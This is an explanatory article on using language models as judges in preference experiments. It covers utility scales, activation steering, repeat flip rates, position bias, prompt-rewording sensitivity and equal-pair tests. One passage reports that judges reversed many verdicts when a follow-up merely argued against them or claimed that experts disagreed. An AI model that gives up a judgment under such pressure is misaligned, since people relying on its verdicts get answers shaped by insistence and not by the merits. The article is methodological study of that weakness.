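# Language model judges in preference experiments, and how irrelevant steering directions move their verdicts

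## What a model judge measures in a preference experiment

A preference experiment on a language model tests which of two things the model prefers, or which of two answers is better. Researchers run these experiments to learn what a model values, to compare models, and to collect training data. The experiments often need thousands of comparisons, and human judges are slow and expensive, so a language model usually gives the verdicts.

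A researcher might have a model choose between two tasks, such as writing a short poem about a lighthouse and sorting twenty invoices by date. The researcher pastes both into a fixed template. The template in the research report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* opens with "You will be given two tasks. Choose one and complete it." and has the model begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The model processes the whole text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. If the poem is Task A, and the reply starts with "Task A:" and continues with a poem about a lighthouse, a script records that the poem beat the invoices, which is called a pairwise verdict.

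Because the verdict is sampled, the same prompt can produce the opposite verdict on the next run. The researcher therefore repeats the question, say 50 times, with the poem in slot A for half of the runs and in slot B for the rest. If the poem wins 44 times, the experiment has measured a share of 0.88. Any statement about what the model likes is an inference from such shares.

### Three jobs that go by the name of judging

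In the lighthouse example, the model states its own choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used the same setup with outcomes instead of tasks. They showed a model two sentences, such as "You receive a pet parrot", asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They class this as mostly stated preference (what someone answers when asked), as distinct from revealed preference (what an observer can infer from behaviour). The lighthouse template is closer to revealed preference, because the model has to carry out the task it picks. In both setups, the judged system (the model whose choices are being studied) also delivers the verdict.

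Models don't always answer in the requested format. A reply may refuse both tasks, or announce Task A and then do Task B. The researcher can give such a reply to a second model and ask which task the first one took up. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for some of the choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. We can call this job reading. It is also used outside preference work. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, describes a judging pipeline that sorts a model's free text into response types. Reading nearly always has a right answer, and a person can check a sample in an afternoon.

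In grading, the second model reads a question with two answers and decides which is better. Most of these comparisons have no factually correct choice, and the usual standard is which answer people would have chosen.

The team behind the chatbot Vicuna tried using a language model as a grader in a March 2023 blog post. That June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied the method systematically and named it "LLM-as-a-judge". On the paper's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither side called a tie, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. When ties and order-dependent verdicts are included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

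That result made the method respectable, though it concerns one strong model and one set of prompts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the early studies do not establish whether smaller, locally run models judge as reliably. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as a particular model together with a particular prompt template, because models are more sensitive to instructions than people are. This definition is worth adopting. Under it, rewriting the judge prompt (the text that sets out what to compare and how to answer) creates a new judge, even if the model is the same, and the old agreement figures no longer apply automatically.

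A judge can also score a single answer. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise grading scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. But absolute scores, they add, probably fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

One experiment can contain more than one of these jobs, and it helps to keep them separate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first collects a model's own choices between outcomes and uses them to rank the outcomes. The model then writes entries for a competition whose sponsor will fund a certain outcome if the entry wins. For each comparison, it writes one entry with a high-ranked outcome at stake and one with a low-ranked outcome at stake, and judges compare the two entries in both orders. The choices measure which outcomes the model picks, while the judges' verdicts measure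 how well it writes with each outcome at stake. Calling both results "the model's preference" would obscure the study's question, which is whether the first affects the second.

### From verdicts to a scale

A share of 0.88 for one pair is hard to set beside a share of 0.63 for another pair with different options in it. Most experiments therefore turn the shares into a scale. Each option gets a number, its utility, and the chance of choosing A over B rises with the difference between the two utilities. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses the logistic curve for this:

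$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Equal utilities give 0.5. A difference of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or 0.88, so the poem, which won 44 times in 50, has a utility two units higher than the invoices. A difference of 4 gives 0.98. The same formula works for votes by people. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, uses it among other methods to rank the models, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

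Thurstone's model has the normal curve instead. Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an option as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and option A wins when its draw comes out higher. That gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The two scales have different units. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses a simpler version with the denominator fixed at 1, and there a difference of 2 means a share of 0.98, while the poem's 0.88 corresponds to a difference of about 1.2. So a reader who meets "a utility gap of 2" has to find out which curve the researchers used. The zero point is arbitrary on both scales; only differences carry information.

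A program then searches for the utilities that best reproduce all the verdicts. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected verdicts on every possible pair of its 144 scenarios. That made 10,296 pairs at ten queries each, or 102,960 calls to the model. With 10,000 tasks there would be about 50 million pairs, so *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses a procedure from Mazeika and colleagues that needs only about 15 comparisons per task. It repeatedly picks pairs with close current utility estimates and few comparisons so far.

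Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fit the verdicts better as models get larger, and that in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). They take this as evidence of coherent values. A good fit shows that the verdicts follow a stable order, but it doesn't show what the order is based on. For example, a judge that always picked the longer of two texts would never produce a cycle, and a utility scale would fit its verdicts almost perfectly.

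Pooling both orders also hides fixed-letter answers. If a model replies "A" whichever option is listed there, each option wins half the time and the pair looks like a tie. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right reading, because a model that has to choose expresses indifference by sticking to one letter. Utilities from averaged data do predict held-out choices better, which supports the averaging. It is weaker evidence for the claim about indifference, since a simple bias towards one letter that shows only when the options are close would produce the same result.

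### Activations, steering vectors and steering strength

Some experiments go further and alter the model's internal computation while it chooses. A language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the main channel between layers, as a running sum. The sum starts with the numbers for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output. It typically has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum for later layers, unless one of them removes it.

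A list of numbers is a vector, with a direction and a length (its norm). Steering means adding one more vector to the running sum while the model works, with the model's weights left as they are. *Steering Awareness* (2025) writes the step as

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha v$$

where H is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, v the steering vector, and α a number that sets how much of it goes in. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

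The vector usually comes from contrasting two sets of texts. To make the model keener on the lighthouse poem, a researcher might collect texts in which someone is eager to start a task and texts in which someone is reluctant, average the activations over each group at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this for responses labelled "derail", scales the difference to length 1, and adds it at layer 40 at every token position. It also includes a run with α = 0 to measure any drift between the software set-ups separately. *Steering Awareness* instead adds its vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Because steering methods differ in these ways, any report of a result should include the layer and the token positions.

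Once added to the residual stream, the vector affects the output in two ways. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) distinguishes the vector's direct contribution, which the stream carries to the final layer, from the changes it causes in what later layers compute. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that, as a result, one fixed vector can have different effects in different contexts.

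Steering strength is the hardest detail to compare across reports. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the multiplier on the vector, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. But the size of the change also depends on the vector's length, and *Steering Awareness* deliberately keeps its vectors at whatever length the raw difference of averages gave them. Using a fixed length would not help much, because the typical size of activations can vary between layers. If the typical activation has norm 200 at one layer and 20 at another, a vector of length 10 is 5% of that norm at the first layer and 50% at the second.

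*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by making α a fraction of the norm of the very activation that receives the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \hat{v}$$

with v̂ the vector scaled to length 1. The size of the push then has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. Gilg and colleagues use a near relative, a fraction of the average norm at the layer. Equal fractions still need not have equal effects. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which steering proved fragile and highly sensitive to the chosen strength, and finding a good value has traditionally meant an expensive search through many settings.

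### Where something irrelevant can get in

A change is irrelevant here if it has no bearing on which option is better or which one the model prefers. Such a change can enter a preference experiment at three places.

A researcher can make changes in three places. The first is the judge prompt, where the researcher can swap the invoices into slot A or replace "choose" with "select". The second is the activations of the judged system, where the researcher can add a random vector or one built from texts about an unrelated subject. The third is the activations of the judge.

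When a model judge reads and grades text, the judge and the model being judged are normally separate. If the researcher steers only the model that writes, the steering vector can affect the verdict only through the text. Steering may make the text worse, or so garbled that the judge has to guess, but anyone can inspect it. If the same steered copy of the model also does the judging, the vector can affect the verdict without changing the text.

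When a model states its own choice, it is both the judge and the system being judged, so steering one also steers the other. The model uses the activations that may encode a preference for poems to track which task was in which slot, follow the format instruction, and produce the answer letter as well. A changed verdict may therefore reflect a changed preference or a disruption to the judging process.

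A researcher with numbers for only one pair cannot tell a weaker preference from random reversals or a bias toward one slot. Suppose that under steering the poem's share falls from 0.88 to 0.70. The gap on the logistic scale shrinks from 2 to 0.85, which could mean that the model's preference for the poem has weakened. But the share would also fall to 0.70 if the preference were unchanged and the vector made the model name the wrong slot in 24% of runs. Wei and colleagues call random reversals of this kind flipping noise. The share pooled across the two orders would also be 0.70 if the model wrote "Task A" in 47% of runs regardless of which task was there, and otherwise chose as before.

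The last of these is easy to detect by analysing the two orders separately. If the poem's unsteered share was 88% in both orders, it would now win 94% of the time from slot A and 46% from slot B. Flipping noise looks the same from either slot, and a change of preference may too, so the researcher needs other pairs to distinguish them. Reversals at a constant rate pull every pair towards one half. An option that used to win 12% of its runs would rise to 30%, whether or not it had anything to do with poems, whereas a weaker preference for poems should not affect a choice between two spreadsheets. In real disturbances, the rate of reversal may well depend on the pair.

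## Measuring how far a verdict moves when only the prompt changes

The share of verdicts that pick the poem can also change without steering. The same prompt, sent again, may return the other task, and a different order or wording may shift the share further. A researcher has to know how large these changes are before attributing a fall from 0.88 to 0.70 to a steering vector.

The measurement takes four steps: repeating the identical prompt, swapping the options, rewording the prompt, and adding pairs with no real difference between the options. Repetition has to come first because every swapped or reworded prompt is also a new run, so its verdict can differ by chance alone. Only repeating the identical prompt shows how often that happens.

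### Repeating the identical prompt

Take a judge that picks A with probability 0.9 on some pair. Two runs disagree if the first gives A and the second B, or the other way round, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For any verdict with two possible outcomes,

$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Researchers use "flip rate" both for this number and for the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one. Yagubyan (2026) uses the second definition in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. That share is 10% for the judge above, so one paper could report 10% and another 18% for the same behaviour.

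Yagubyan collected two answers to each of 29 tasks, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and asked each judge 50 times per task which answer was better. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both small, old models. The pairs were deliberately close in quality. When the judges scored the answers singly, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the task's most common verdict, but this flip rate varied widely between tasks. The median task had a flip rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% with each judge. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie.

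The paper describes the average minority share of 13.6% as one verdict in seven changing on a re-run, which is probably too low. If we ignore ties, that share means that between 13.6% and 23.5% of re-runs disagree. The rate is 13.6% if all the noise comes from a few tasks where either verdict is equally likely, and 23.5% if every task is equally noisy.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so a judge that tends to pick the same position also produces flips, and the 13.6% may include position effects as well as chance. The order should stay fixed in the first step to avoid mixing the two.

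Newer judges are more likely to give the same verdict when asked again, at least when choosing between answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave five judges from 2026 the same 439 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions twice. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 97.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 96.4%. Two smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, did so about 91% of the time.

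Many experimenters try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. With this setting, Yagubyan's mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that rounding and batching on the provider's servers cause the remaining flips. If the order was still shuffled in these runs, position bias could also explain some of them, including those on the one question that split evenly.

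In preference experiments, temperature 0 also hides how strongly a judge favors an answer. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.52 and one that gives it 0.99 both answer A every time. If a reworded prompt lowers the first judge's probability to 0.49, its answer flips in every run. When the share itself is the measurement, as with the poem, sampling many times at temperature 1 or reading the probabilities of the answer tokens directly works better.

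#### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

Suppose each run is right with probability 0.8 and the runs err independently. A majority of five is right whenever at least three runs are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

That is a large gain for four extra calls, but real judges gain less. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Raising this to 95% took eleven runs, whereas three would have been enough if every task had been equally noisy. Most of the noise came from 15 harder tasks with a mean flip rate of 23.6%. These needed 15 runs to reach even 90% agreement, while the easy tasks hardly needed a second run.

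Now suppose that the judge is right on every run for 80 pairs out of 100 and wrong on every run for the other 20, because the worse answer is in the position it favours. A single run is still right 80% of the time, but a majority vote over any number of runs is also right on exactly those 80 pairs. Voting helps when the errors differ between runs. If every run shares the same bias, voting only makes the biased answer more likely. For example, if each run is wrong on a pair with probability 0.8, a majority of five is wrong 94% of the time.

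Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found judges that come close to this. They ran 21 judges at temperature 0 in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest repeat reliability of the judges they tested for it (0.992) and the strongest position bias of all 21. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-strongest position bias and a reliability of 0.988. Both judges would look excellent in a paper that reported only repeat agreement.

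### Swapping the options

The second step is to show the judge the same pair with A and B swapped. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. The remaining pairs are position flips, and some papers call their share the conflict rate. Zheng and colleagues reported position consistency in 2023 under the name "consistency", and found that most judges of the time favoured the first slot. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) adds preference fairness, which measures how far the judge leans towards one slot.

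Norman and colleagues measure the lean as the distance between the first slot's share of wins over both orders and one half. Qwen 3 8B's lean of 0.192 means that one slot won about 69% of the time. The lean cannot replace the flip count, because a judge that chose the first slot in both orders on half of the pairs, and the second slot in both orders on the other half, would have a lean of zero but flip on every pair.

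Some verdicts flip by chance. A judge that ignores position and picks its favourite with probability 0.9 still gives different winners in the two orders 18% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues therefore calculate an "excess", which is the share of verdicts that a change to the prompt reverses minus the share that repeating the same prompt reverses. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, also measured both repetition stability and position consistency, for 15 judges on 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. They concluded that position bias is not random chance. It varied a lot between judges and tasks, and it depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers but only weakly on the length of the prompt.

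#### Why close pairs flip, and what averaging does to them

A small model shows why the quality gap matters so much. Let d be an option's true lead in utility on the logistic scale, and suppose that the first slot adds a fixed bonus b, while the second subtracts it. The option then wins with probability

$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}$$

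With a first-slot bonus of 2 and a lead of 1, the leading option wins 95% of its runs from the first slot and 27% from the second. With a lead of 4, it wins 99.8% from the first slot and 88% from the second. The bias is the same size in both cases, but it changes which option usually wins only when the lead is 1.

The standard remedy is to average the shares over both orders. For the close pair, that gives 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45 on the logistic curve, although the true lead is 1. The average favours the right option, but it makes the preference look less than half as strong as it is. If the bonus adds on this scale, converting each order's share to a lead first (3 and −1) and then averaging gives the correct lead of 1. The difference matters little for ranking two answers, but it matters a great deal for an experiment that compares the strength of a preference before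 and after some change, because a stronger slot bias would look like a weaker preference.

#### Old judges, new judges

The best evidence on judges from 2026 comes from a re-run of CALM, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. CALM takes a question with a better and a worse answer, changes one thing that should not affect the verdict, and checks whether the verdict holds. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of its twelve bias tests and added three of their own. They tested five judges from 2026 and two of CALM's original judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 reversed verdicts per hundred in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 in GPT-4o, and at most 6 in any of the 2026 judges.

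Some new models still show position bias. Norman and colleagues found a lean of only 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2. How often judges reversed their verdicts after a swap also depended on the material. The median judge did so on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench, which consists of chat questions, and on 17% in JudgeBench, which has harder items with an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed themselves less often on the harder set.

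A judge's position bias in one study may not predict its bias in another, as results for Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) show. Norman and colleagues measured a lean of 0.041 for it on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, and reports 908 comparisons in which the order affected its verdict. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. The two studies used different judge prompts as well as different texts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Long texts seem to be especially hard for older models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after a swap on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long outputs.

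Position bias can also return with new kinds of judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Most are ordinary language models with further training. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 per hundred, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Such an instruction is therefore no substitute for running both orders. Running both doubles the number of calls, but some may be avoidable, since the probes in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) could predict from a judge's activations which of its verdicts would flip.

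### Rewording the prompt

The third step keeps the options in the same positions and changes the instruction. The basic measure is agreement across templates, which is the share of items on which two wordings of the same request get the same verdict. It doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdicts under both wordings scores 100%.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the largest test of this kind so far, with 880 items and 25 judges. In one pair of instructions, the first asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second asks "Is the following statement accurate?" Both take a yes or no answer. Each judge saw every item four times, twice in each wording. The score is the judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. The table shows how many percentage points the rewording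 reduced agreement by on average.

| What the judge decides | Permitted answers | Judges counted | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Is this statement true? | yes, no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better? | A, B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A, B | 24 | 3.4 points |

The judges include several models from 2026, but most are small or mid-sized and none comes from OpenAI. Models from one vendor tend to share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't treat them as independent evidence. With that correction, only the losses on coherence and truth were reliably larger than 2 points, their threshold for practical interest. They acknowledge that they set this threshold after the first results were in.

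The third row is closest to a preference experiment, and its average combines judges that rewording affected very differently. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.9 points and Kimi K3 lost 1.5, but Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1.

#### When the two wordings don't ask the same thing

In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one of the paraphrased factuality templates reversed the expected answers, which raised the measured disagreement for all judges. For example, if one template asks whether a statement is correct and another asks whether it contains a mistake, a consistent judge answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so a script that compares the two words records a flip on every item. The same version always listed the correct candidate first in pairwise items, so a judge that answered "A" to everything looked perfect.

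The team withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark, and nobody should use the old figures. In the new version, an automatic check confirms that both templates in a pair permit the same answers and that "yes" means the same in both. It is harder to establish that two wordings call for the same judgment. No person or independent model has rated the 40 pairs of instructions, so some of the lost agreement may come from small differences in meaning.

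*The Coin Flip Judge?* has a similar weakness in its rewording test. Yagubyan tried a second template on ten questions, with 20 runs per question, template and judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge. With so few combinations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and some of the five may be close votes that another 20 runs with the original template would also have reversed. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing. These problems make the 25% hard to compare with the 4.5 points from JudgeSense. JudgeSense also used only preference pairs where human voters had a clear favourite, and close pairs should flip more often.

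#### The trouble with subtracting agreement

The difference between two agreement rates is harder to read than it looks. Let a judge choose A with probability p under the first wording and q under the second. Its agreement across wordings is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If we subtract this from its agreement with itself, averaged over the two wordings, nearly everything cancels:

$$\text{agreement lost} = (p-q)^2$$

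Suppose a new wording lowers the poem's share of verdicts from 0.9 to 0.7. Two verdicts agree 82% of the time under the first wording and 58% under the second, for an average of 70%. Verdicts from different wordings agree 66% of the time, so agreement falls by only 4 points although the share moved by 20. At temperature 0, by contrast, a drop in the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49 turns every A into a B, and agreement on that pair falls by 100 points.

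A noisy judge can therefore look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software, in batches of fifty, and compared the results with direct calls. On coherence, its agreement with itself dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two measures shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, so the judge looked less sensitive to rewording even though both kinds of agreement had fallen. They don't interpret results where self-agreement is below 90%, which removed 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. Some recent models fall below that threshold on coherence even with direct calls at temperature 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, repeated its own rating on only 74% of summaries.

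An experiment with many runs per pair can avoid the problem by comparing the shares themselves. The standard error of a share p from n runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.05 for the poem's 0.88 from 50 runs. If the share fell to 0.70, also from 50 runs, the drop would be 2.3 times the standard error of the difference between the two shares. That is enough to take seriously in a single planned comparison, but it would be weak evidence if the researcher had picked that pair out of a hundred because it moved the most.

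#### Scores move more than choices

The coherence task stands out in JudgeSense partly because the judge gives a score on a five-point scale, so a verdict has more nearby values to move to. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point.

Scores also change when the same judge scores the same answer again. In Yagubyan's data, this noise between runs accounted for 45% of the variance in scores from 1 to 10, and a single score had a margin of about ±1.2 points. If a judge gives one answer an 8 and another a 9, that is weak evidence that it prefers the second. The wording of a scoring prompt therefore needs the same test as that of a pairwise prompt, and studies should report how many points the scores moved as well as how many scores changed.

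### Adding pairs with no real difference

A judge can be steady under repetition, swapping and rewording and still prefer one of two equal texts. The last step tests for this with pairs that are equal by construction. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) allows judges to answer A, B or tie, and defines dark current as the rate at which a judge picks a winner between two exact copies of the same text. The term comes from the small current that flows in a light sensor even when no light falls on it.

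In one test, two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, compared two identical answers to each of 102 questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2, under both a neutral judge prompt and a stricter one. Neither model chose a winner under either prompt, though with 102 questions the true rate could still be as high as 2.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. When the test was repeated with two other models, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, chose a winner twice under the neutral prompt, which was too many to certify a rate below the test's 5% limit.

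Exact copies therefore pose little problem for most of these judges, but the kind of copy matters. In an exploratory test, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty or blank answers. The pooled false preference rate of 67% therefore doesn't show how the model treats real text.

#### Equal quality in different words

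Equal answers with different wording are a harder test. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs in which both answers met exactly the same items on a checklist, and showed each pair in both orders. They split the false preferences into three kinds:

$$\text{false preference} = \text{same answer twice} + \text{same slot twice} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{winner in one order only})$$

The first term is the share of pairs where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. The second is the share where it picks the same slot in both, and the last covers pairs that it calls a tie in only one order. Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner every time, but it picked the same slot twice in 58 of the 60 pairs, so its choices were almost entirely position bias. Qwen2.5-14B chose a winner 99% of the time, preferring the same answer in 27 pairs and the same slot in 32. The larger Qwen2.5-32B chose a winner only 26% of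 the time, mostly in pairs that it called a tie in the other order. All three models are older, and ten synthetic tasks are limited evidence. The method of splitting the rate is more useful than these results, because averaging over both orders removes only the same-slot share.

The 27 pairs on which Qwen2.5-14B kept choosing the same answer are harder to interpret. Two answers can meet the same criteria and still differ in clarity or tone, so a stable preference between them may be reasonable. Usami and colleagues left out 51 further pairs because nobody had verified that the answers were equivalent. They could verify equivalence for computer programs, so they wrote pairs of differently worded programs and ran them on every permitted input. They then gave three current open-weight models 96 pairs in which both programs always produced the same output. When told to judge only correctness,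 all three models called every pair a tie in both orders.

#### A judge that always answers "tie"

A judge could pass every test with equal pairs by never choosing a winner, so the test set also needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For Qwen2.5-32B, the stricter prompt removed all false preferences on the checklist pairs, but it also reduced the detection rate for a small real difference from 94% to 50%. On the 102 benchmark questions, a stricter prompt raised the share of ties from almost none to a third of the comparisons. Wrong choices fell from 17% to 8%, but correct ones fell from 82% to 59%. Whether the stricter prompt is better depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than a tie.

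The loss of correct choices also depended on the order of the options. In one order, the success rate fell from 87% to 46%, and in the other only from 78% to 72%. Usami and colleagues can't rule out a drift in the serving software as the cause, but the difference is still a good reason to run every wording in both orders rather than test wording and order separately. The stricter prompt hardly affected newer models (qwen3.8-flash-next and gpt-oss-120b) on the same questions.

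#### Equal pairs when ties are forbidden

The lighthouse template does not permit a tie, so the model has to choose even between two copies of the same task. A single verdict on an equal pair is therefore not an error, so the useful measure is the share of runs each slot wins. If the poem is in both slots, any departure from one half is a slot effect. For example, if Task A wins 35 of 50 runs, the slot bonus is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, on the logistic scale.

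The second kind of equal pair could be two nearly identical chores, such as sorting twenty invoices from March and sorting twenty from May. If the model picks March 80% of the time in both orders, it is responding to something in the text. It may have a real but pointless preference, or the judge prompt may favour a certain word. The researcher can't tell which from the results, but can see how large a share can get when the difference between the options is of no interest. A share of 0.70 for the poem is less impressive by comparison.

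### Irrelevant remarks and later challenges

Two other changes leave both options as they were. The first adds a remark about them, such as the claim in CALM that 90% of people prefer answer B. Lukassen and colleagues count a bias only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 per hundred. By this rule, neither the alleged majority nor replacing "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with famous model names biased any of the five judges of 2026. The alleged majority did bias five of the eight typed decision models. Two of these five were built on Qwen3.8-27B and had excesses of 26 and 27 per hundred, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

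CALM adds a note saying that one of the assistants is, for example, a woman or a refugee. Lukassen and colleagues included a control worth copying, the same kind of note with "software engineer" in it. For the typed decision models, the typical excess was 3 per hundred with the identities and 4 with the neutral note. Without the control, the 3 would have looked like a small prejudice rather than the effect of adding any note.

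Cues inside the answers move verdicts more, but they are less clearly irrelevant. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, and judges from 2026 reacted to tone at least as much as older ones. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so some may have made the answer less clear.

The typed decision models' verdicts were more likely to be reversed when the models had given them with low probability. Excluding emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer, the prompt changes reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. When the prompt swapped the order of the answers or claimed that a majority favored one, on roughly a fifth of the prompts the typical model moved its probability by more than 0.10 but kept the same choice.

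The second kind of change is a follow-up message sent after the verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models, judge 100 pairs at temperature 0, then continued the conversation. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But a follow-up that argued for the rejected answer flipped 49% of the verdicts, and one that claimed experts disagreed flipped 74%.

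They also ran a version in which the follow-up named one of the answers regardless of the first verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts flipped. The named answer won 49.4% of the time after these challenges and 51.3% after neutral reconsideration, so the challenges changed verdicts without making the named answer more likely to win. This is hard to reconcile with the first result. If the named answer makes no difference, arguments against the first verdict should overturn about as many verdicts in both versions, but they overturned far more in the first. The 49% is best read as what these two old models did under one particular set of challenges.

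In a preference experiment, adding a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" makes a new judge, which needs its own baseline. The baseline should include challenges in favour of the option the model has already chosen, since those may also reverse its choice.

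## Why a meaningless vector can change a verdict

Adding a random vector to a model's activations can change how often the model picks the poem, even though the vector has nothing to do with poems or invoices. The vector may blur the model's comparison of the two tasks, push it towards the task in one slot, damage the text it writes, or make some of its replies unusable. It may also happen to resemble a direction that is relevant to the choice. Each mechanism produces a different pattern in the data, and a simple model of how a choice is made makes these patterns easier to compare.

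The model gives the log-odds of choosing slot A, which is the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = s\,(u_A - u_B) + b$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of the options in slots A and B. The sharpness s measures how clearly the model tells the options apart, and b is its position bias, which favours slot A when positive. Without steering, we can set s to 1 and b to 0. The poem's utility lead of 2 then gives a share of 0.88, as before.

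A real change of preference alters the utilities, while a general disturbance can alter s or b without changing them. To tell these apart, the researcher needs pairs without a poem, as with flipping noise. Even then, halving every utility would produce the same shares as halving the sharpness. This matters little in an experiment about poems, since neither change is specific to poems.

### Lost sharpness

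If a vector halves the sharpness s, the log-odds for the poem fall from 2 to 1 and its share falls from 0.88 to 0.73, though no preference has changed. For a pair with log-odds of 4, the share falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Every share moves towards one half but none crosses it, so lost sharpness can make a preference look weaker but can't reverse it. It therefore can't explain what happened when Gilg and colleagues steered with their preference vector, which moved the share of runs that chose the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99.

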